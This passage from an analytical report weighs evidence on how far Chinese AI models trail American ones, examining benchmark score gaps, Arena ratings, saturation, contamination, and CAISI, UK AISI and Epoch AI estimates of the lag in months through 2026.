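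Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) summarised the commission's March 2021 final report as finding that the US lead had shrunk from a "dominant head start" to just a few years, and that China risked moving ahead within a decade. The commission cited China's plans, resources and progress, and called the country "an AI peer" in many areas and a leader in some applications (reported in part by The Washington Times, 2021).

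That finding partly supports Kratsios. A few years is a long lead in AI, much longer than the half-year that most experts estimated in 2026. Schmidt's prediction for 2020 had also failed by his own commission's estimate. But the commission thought the lead had already shrunk by early 2021, while Kratsios said it narrowed between 2020 and 2024. The commission was also asking for billions of dollars in public money, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

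Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, gave the bleakest judgement. In October 2021 he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal", as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. The first remark is a forecast, but the second describes the state of the race when he spoke. DW reported his view under the headline *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021).

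Chaillan's evidence came mostly from inside the government. He said that cyber defences in some departments were at "kindergarten level". The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* reported that he had complained in his resignation letter that the Pentagon was setting up critical infrastructure to fail and that its leaders had not supported him even on basic computing. This evidence concerns how well the American armed forces were adopting software, and reveals very little about whether American companies had better AI. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI* (2021) rejected his conclusion within days.

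### Which leads were wide

*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, January 2020) examined who was leading in AI and how to measure it, and found no easy answers. Six years later, it is easier to say which American leads were wide.

The American lead in large language models was comfortable, at least until Chinese developers matched GPT-3's training compute in late 2021. The lead in chips was also comfortable. Ding and Xiao studied 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, and only three had documentation saying that their developers had not used Nvidia's chips. The United States was also well ahead in private investment by the figures Kratsios used, although Nextgov had reported that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017.

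The American lead in AI research and adoption was already contested. In March 2021 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described the United States and China as "peer nations" in the study of AI. The 2019 scorecard and the White House differed on which country was ahead in adoption. Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face recognition, and Kratsios was worried about Chinese technology companies winning customers abroad.

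"Comfortable" is therefore a fair word for the American position in language models and chips in 2020, but too strong for AI as a whole. Few people at the time would have judged the race by language models. Kratsios's 2019 list and the scorecard's six categories both left them out, and Allison's main worry was data. Language models, where the lead looks most comfortable in hindsight, became central to the competition only later.

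## Score gaps on public tests and leaderboards

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), provides the best numerical support for Kratsios's sentence. This yearly survey of the field compares the best American and Chinese models on four well-known benchmarks at two points a year apart.

| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
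|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions that include images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Writing short computer programs | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

The American lead almost disappeared on three of the four tests, which easily fits Kratsios's words "begun to close significantly". He could have cited these figures, since the report came out about five months before he first used the sentence.

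The figures don't go back to 2020, so they can't show whether the gap shrank steadily from then on, or widened sharply when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and then closed within a year or so. Stanford HAI also took many of the scores from companies' own papers and announcements, and assumed the companies had reported them accurately.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The AI Index also uses Arena, a public website (formerly Chatbot Arena) where people compare models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena combines the votes into ratings with a method borrowed from chess. It looks for the set of ratings that best predicts the results of all the comparisons, using this formula:

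chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their comparisons. A model 100 points ahead should win 64%, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. Beating a highly rated model raises a model's rating more than beating a low-rated one, because the win was less likely under the formula.

The best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 9.26% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. These figures match the drop Abiri describes, from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview 1,464. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

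If the leader has a rating of 1,500, a model rated 2.7% lower has about 1,460, or 40 points less. According to the formula, the leader should win about 56% of comparisons. Someone who tried the two models a few times would probably not notice which was better. In January 2026 Kratsios told Webster that the American lead was "very obvious", but two months later Arena's visitors would have preferred the best Chinese model's answer more than 40% of the time.

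The percentage means little, because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 2,500 and 2,460 points, and the gap would be 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8%, but either way the leader would still win 56% of the time.

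The table converts the gaps into expected wins. The approximate ratings for May 2023 come from Fortune (2026). Those from August 2026 onwards come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The January 2024 row is an estimate that puts the best Chinese model near 1,150.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Expected American wins |
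|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | over 30% | about 85% or more |
| January 2024 | about 1,255 | about 1,150 | about 105 | 9.3% | about 65% |
| February 2025, 2025 edition | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| February 2025, 2026 edition | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Early August 2026 | 1,509 | 1,496 | 13 | 0.9% | 52% |
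| Early September 2026 | 1,507 | 1,489 | 18 | 1.2% | 53% |
| Late November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 | 2.6% | 56% |

Most of the narrowing on Arena happened before the spring of 2025. Since then the gap has fluctuated without a clear trend, and in November 2026 it was wider than in February 2025. Kratsios's comparison therefore ends close to when the gap stopped narrowing.

The May 2023 row probably exaggerates the early American lead. The Chinese model in that comparison was ChatGLM-6B, which had about six billion parameters. Tsinghua researchers had built a model more than 20 times as large, GLM-130B, the year before. Some of the later narrowing may simply reflect larger Chinese models being added to the site.

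The two editions of the AI Index also report different gaps for February 2025. In the 2025 edition, a Google model led DeepSeek's R1 by 23 points, while in the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o1 led it by only 5. The newer figures include an adjustment for style, which reduces the advantage of long or neatly formatted answers.

### When both models approach full marks

Arena ratings have no upper limit, but benchmarks scored out of 100 can saturate. Suppose one model gets 80% of the questions right and another gets 60%. A year later they score 96% and 90%, so the gap has fallen from 20 points to 6. A fairer comparison uses the odds of success, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one.

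| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap | Stronger model's odds | Weaker model's odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Second year | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 | 2.7 |

By this measure the weaker model has not caught up at all. By number of mistakes, it appears to have fallen further behind, because it used to make twice as many as the stronger model and now makes two and a half times as many.

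Harder tests can reveal differences between models that easier tests miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers to each question. By early 2026, MMLU-Pro no longer clearly separated the top models either. The top 15, several of them Chinese, all scored between 87% and 91%, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored higher than the company's much newer GPT-5.2.

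Saturation explains only part of the narrowing in 2024. On MMMU, a test that includes images, the best American score rose from 59.4% to 78.2%, while the American lead reported by Stanford HAI fell from 13.5 points to 8.1. Subtracting the lead from the American score gives 45.9% and then 70.1% for the best Chinese model. The ratio of the American model's odds of answering correctly to the Chinese model's fell from 1.7 to 1.5, so the Chinese models did catch up, though by less than the change in points suggests.

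Chinese models caught up much more on MMLU. When two scores are 17.5 points apart, the higher-scoring model's odds of answering correctly are at least twice the other's. At that ratio, the gap would have shrunk to 0.3 points only if the leader had scored about 99.7%. The best models at the end of 2024 scored in the low 90s, so nearly all of the narrowing came from Chinese models catching up on the test rather than from scores approaching 100%.

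### Why a score can flatter a model

A model can catch up on a test without becoming more capable. Developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published, so the training data may include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can recall the answer to a problem it could not have solved. Stanford HAI described research by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

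Contamination could create a false narrowing of the gap only if it raised Chinese scores more than American ones. This may have happened on some tests, but the AI Index does not compare contamination by country.

Developers also decide which results to publish and how to run the tests. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score obtained by prompting the model to reason step by step, using a method that other developers had not used. Outside testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported, which is a good reason for bodies such as CAISI to run their own tests.

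The choice of test can decide who appears to be winning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared American and Chinese models on nine benchmarks in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest, with 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work by typing commands into a computer. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research in the same kind of setting, it scored 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

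Arena is less exposed to ordinary contamination because visitors write their own questions, but companies can still influence their ratings. In a 2025 analysis that Stanford HAI summarised, Singh and colleagues argued that rankings become less reliable when companies can privately test or swap versions of a model. They also found that some companies had better access to Arena's data than others, and that training on such data improved results on tests derived from Arena.

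A company can raise its published rating without building a better model by privately entering several versions and publishing only the one rated highest. If it enters ten equally good versions, and random error gives each rating a margin of 10 points either way, the highest rating will be about 8 points too high on average. That would have mattered little in January 2024, when the gap was around 105 points, but it is more than the 5-point gap of February 2025.

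The best-known accusation of this kind was against Meta, an American company. In 2025 critics said it had used special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the leaderboard and might have trained the model on test questions, which Meta disputed. So it isn't clear that selective submission makes the gap between the countries look smaller than it is, and it may sometimes make the gap look larger.

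### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Two DeepSeek models are the main reason to think the convergence was real. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, came out in the last week of 2024. Stanford HAI reported that it beat leading models on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although it took far less computing power to develop than the most advanced models.

DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier, it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek trained it by having it write a group of answers to each problem, scoring them with a program that applied fixed rules, and making the better answers in each group more likely. This method was simpler than earlier ones because it didn't need worked examples of the reasoning or a second model to judge each answer.

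R1's Arena rating is better evidence than its benchmark scores, because R1 could not have memorised answers to questions that visitors had just written. Attractive formatting does not explain its position either, since R1 was even closer to the leader in the ratings adjusted for style. Anyone could also download R1 and test it without relying on DeepSeek's figures. Chinese models narrowed the gap in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and questions with images, as well as among Arena's users. No single flaw in testing would easily explain all of these gains.

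R1 did not clearly take the lead. Stanford HAI wrote at one point that DeepSeek had briefly surpassed the best American systems, but its own ratings for February 2025 put R1 5 points behind, which is practically a tie. R1's release contributed to a temporary fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of American technology companies, but the fall reflected investors' fears about cheaper competition and is weak evidence of the model's quality.

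V3 and the year-end benchmark scores directly support the claim about 2024. R1 came too late to be direct evidence, but it makes it less likely that those results were a fluke.

### The standings in late 2026

Chinese models did well on Arena in the summer of 2026. IT之家 reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered the overall top ten in July and took first place in front-end development, which means building the parts of a website that users see. It also reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was in fifth place overall at the start of August, 13 points behind the leader. Five weeks later, after more people had voted, the model's rating had fallen by 16 points, according to IT之家, which was more than its earlier gap to the leader.

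In the week of 23–29 November, Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd but was only 39 points below the leader, whose rating was uncertain by 10 points either way. Several of the models in between were versions from the same few American companies.

The gap was wider on Arena's more specialised rankings. In front-end development, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was ninth, 70 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it should lose about 60% of comparisons between the two. Arena scores agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, on a separate percentage scale. Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% on that scale, and Qwen4-Max, the best Chinese model, scored 7.3%.

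Arena's overall ranking no longer separates the strongest American models well either. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both March and November, and in November it was one point above Fable 5.2, a much newer model from the same company. Many visitors probably ask questions that both models can answer well. A small gap in the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good at difficult work.

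Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score, gives difficult work more weight. In September it removed GPQA because the best models had saturated it. In October it replaced or revised more tests, so that 60% of the index now depends on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model then rose from 3 points to 12. The leader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46, so the gap is close to a comparison of the US and China. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's parameters, and the best models that people could already download, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32, less than the 36 points of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

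Harder questions seem to explain more of the Chinese models' lost ground than private ones do, though the models might also have done unusually well on public questions through contamination or careful preparation. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader most on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, by 31 points, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, by 29. Artificial Analysis did not describe either test as private. On a private set of physics problems, Kimi trailed by 27 points. The 3-point gap on the older index was probably too small.

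The gap grew again in November, after the new tests were in place. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 43, 3 points behind Kimi. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above its predecessor and second to Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At the end of the month, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, found no Chinese model in the top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11th, 18 points behind the leader by 刘's count and 19 by the published scores.

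## How many months Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They have usually needed six to nine months to match the leading American models released since. The lag therefore fell sharply during 2024, as Kratsios said of the gap in general, and has changed much less since. These figures are rough because they depend on which tests and models are used and how the months are counted.

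### Two ways to count the months

The usual way to measure the gap is to count the months from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches it. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used for this comparison. In the May 2026 edition, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, so Chinese developers took a little over eight months to pass GPT-5.

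The other way to measure the gap is to start with the Chinese model and find when American models first passed its score. American models stayed below Kimi K2.6's 151.6 points until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. By this count, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind when it came out.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different lags. Chinese developers took eight months to pass one particular model, while the Americans had been ahead of the best Chinese model for five months. The second lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. It will therefore be much longer if measured just before a Chinese release than a week later.

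### How CAISI puts models on one scale

The US government's estimates come from CAISI, which described its method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to work out how able students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. The method has five steps:

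1. CAISI runs the models on its benchmarks and records which tasks each one solves. The chart in the V4 Pro evaluation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.
2. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), which is short for 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If θ equals δ, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as θ pulls ahead.
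3. It finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. The five subject areas count equally, as do the benchmarks within each area, so a test with hundreds of tasks does not swamp one with 30.
4. It converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. Arena's ratings use the same scale for the odds of winning a vote.
5. It plots the scores against release dates and draws one straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the time lag.

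In the V4 Pro evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore higher by this factor:

10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 to 1, so it should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI gave each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds are probably between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek's.

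The 93% applies only to tasks of that one difficulty. Suppose both models solve the easiest third of a benchmark, neither solves the hardest third, and DeepSeek solves half of the rest while GPT-5.5 solves 93%. DeepSeek then scores 50% on the whole benchmark and GPT-5.5 about 64%, which looks like a much smaller advantage. This is one reason the two models were closer on most of CAISI's individual benchmarks than a factor of 14 suggests.

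The method also gives each model a single capability score, which assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is equally better at everything else. The results below don't fit that assumption very well. A model that matches American models at mathematics but is far behind at hacking gets a score in between, so its lag in months may not describe either skill.

### What CAISI had found before the hearing

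By the time Kratsios testified, CAISI had tested the capabilities of four Chinese models. The first three were DeepSeek models, which CAISI tested in the assessment that Obernolte praised at the hearing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, announced on 30 September 2025, reported that CAISI had compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

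The announcement gave no lag in months, but it quoted Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was fair for hacking tasks but not for general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 89.8%. CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, so his remark is a reason to check its figures against those of testers with less at stake.

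The fourth model was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. In an evaluation published that December, CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 93.1% on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly more than GPT-5, so the lag had disappeared on those problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, it scored 56.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released more than five months before Kimi, scored 66.7%. The lag on that test was therefore over five months.

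At least in software engineering and hacking, these evaluations support Kratsios's statement to Webster in January 2026 that the American lead was obvious. They provide little evidence of whether the gap had narrowed by 2024, because the oldest Chinese model CAISI tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall, because it performed about as well as GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

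The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. The table gives CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and two of the American models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
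| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, as DeepSeek's results would suggest, but fell well behind on the last three tests. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, and ARC-AGI-2 also used unpublished questions. V4 Pro's low scores on these two tests could mean that contamination had raised its results on the public ones. But it did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI did not list among its uncontaminated tests, so contamination is probably not the whole explanation. Rewriting a program and breaking into a system both take many steps,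 and V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks.

CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them according to the results. A list drawn up beforehand can still favour one side, so DeepSeek's defenders could object that CAISI chose tests on which American models do well. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 is harder to dismiss as an American government test, because an independent foundation runs it.

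CAISI also took some care to treat V4 Pro fairly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an evaluator trying to make American AI look good might have left out.

Other developers report flattering scores too, not just DeepSeek. The research project SPAR (2026) compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the two countries varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric, so it is less surprising that estimates range from two months to eight.

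### Six months for GLM-5.2

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which implies a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

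The lag seems to have shrunk from eight months to six between April and June, but the change may not be real. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on all seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and software, and was behind it on PortBench. Its clearest gain was in hacking. CAISI also dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, from the second evaluation and used 15 benchmarks instead of 16.

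The results also depended on how CAISI ran the tests. It used a prompt written by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. On longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same computation budget, which is fair in one sense but disadvantages a model that needs more steps to reach the same answer.

### Cybersecurity

The best evidence that the lag has shrunk since 2025 comes from tests of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose parameters their developers keep private, by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two open-weight models the institute tested in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were both Chinese, and the closed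 models it compared them with were American.

UK AISI used two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. UK AISI chose the tasks from a larger set so that it could compare the results with older ones. The tasks therefore measure change over time better than CAISI's two evaluations do.

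The other kind of test was a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that the model has to break into on its own. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and wasn't the best American model at the time. The gap of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and V4 Pro was further behind on the longer attack.

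UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also cautioned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest advances in hacking it had recorded. A four-month lag behind the models of February 2026 could become a much longer lag behind those of April.

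Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 465* that the lag was longer on the simulated network because open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than private ones. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits CAISI's results on PortBench. The blogger gleech raised the same possibility about Chinese models on unfamiliar tasks, though only as a "maybe".

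### Whether the lag has shrunk since 2023

CAISI's published trend starts with the reasoning models of late 2024, so it can't be used to test Kratsios's claim about the years before. Epoch AI's scores go back to 2023. In an earlier edition of those scores, with data up to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

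Epoch AI got these figures by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting the time since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This is the second way of counting, and it makes the early figures hard to interpret. In July 2023 the measured lag could not have been much more than four months, because GPT-4 was only four months old, but Chinese developers took another ten months to pass it.

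The lag is clearer from how long Chinese models took to pass particular American ones. The first row below is Epoch AI's own finding, and the other rows follow from its published scores and dates.

| American model | Released | Chinese model that scored higher | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not named | May 2024 | 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6 months |
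| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 months |

These are upper limits, because a Chinese model that Epoch AI did not score may have reached the same level sooner. Even so, the lag was clearly much shorter at the end of 2024 than at the start. It had fallen even further since 2020, when Chinese developers may have taken up to two years to match GPT-3's exam results. Kratsios's sentence is therefore right if he meant the lag in months. The table shows no sign that the lag kept shrinking during 2025, and it may have grown a little.

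Small changes in the scores can move the lag by months. In the earlier edition, no Chinese model was within a point of OpenAI's o3, so by Epoch AI's method China was nine months behind on the day Kratsios testified. After Epoch AI recalculated its scores for the May edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 was within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Under the same rule, the new scores give a lag of about five months on that day, because the Americans did not move further ahead until GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

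Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. Its test was generous. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

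Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. That figure covered open-weight models from every country, including Meta's American Llama models, so it doesn't conflict with the seven-month average for China. The estimate has since risen to four months, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking has shrunk. Together, these findings suggest that Chinese models have gained ground in cybersecurity since 2025 but not clearly in general.

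A lag of the same length can cover more progress than it used to. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored about 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, if V4 Pro's score is a good guide to GPT-5's. That is about 54 points a month, or a tenfold improvement in the odds every seven or eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 before DeepSeek matched GPT-5. The lag in 2020 was longer but covered only one or two new models, because OpenAI released them less often.

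### Whether Kimi K3 caught up

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days many people thought the lag had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had caught up with models that had been America's best only weeks earlier. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's tests and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

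Kimi K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If the public benchmarks are a good guide, Kimi K3 therefore trailed Opus 4.8 by only seven weeks. Scaling01 did not think the benchmarks were enough to settle the matter, and Clark also found signs that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to them.

CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and found them better than GLM-5.2's but significantly below those of the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

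| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | not stated as one figure |
| ExploitBench, tasks where the model took full control | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. But it finished a whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

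The assessment does not give the lag in months, and its trend chart is not a sound basis for estimating one. Because of the way they had to run Kimi K3, the two institutes used only a few tests. Its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so they gave that score a wider margin of error than the others. The chart supports little more than The Decoder's description of it, that both countries' models are improving and the Chinese ones are consistently behind.

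In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models overall, with six as his best guess. He noted that the gap was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now". His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it falls between the lag implied by public benchmarks and the lag implied by the model's weak hacking results.

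Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The drop shows how quickly a lag of weeks can grow, although rank doesn't measure how many months behind a model is.

### Models that companies hold back

All these lags are measured from release dates, and measuring from announcements can make them longer. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published in December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement. The version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released, so 13 months is again an upper limit.

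Epoch AI warned that its estimates of the gap may be too low because American laboratories do not always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Release delays at Chinese companies would partly offset this.

An unreleased American model does not always change the lag, though. If a company has a secret model far better than anything on sale, the score gap is larger than the public figures show, but the best Chinese model still matches the same older American model, released on the same date. The lag changes only if a secret American model reached the Chinese model's level before that older model did.

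For its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers cannot use, without the outer safeguards that make the models refuse some requests. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but a customer with a legitimate security task might find the American advantage smaller in practice because the public versions block more requests.

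### What officials and experts have said

The officials and experts who gave a figure in 2026 mostly chose one close to the measurements.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Estimated lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall |
| Epoch AI | May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Open-weight models, overall |
| David Sacks | June | 6–9 months | China, overall |
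| CAISI | July | about 6 months | GLM-5.2, overall |
| UK AISI | July | 4–7 months | Open-weight models, hacking |
| Chris McGuire | July | 6–8 months | China, overall |
| Jake Sullivan | October | about 6 months | China, overall |

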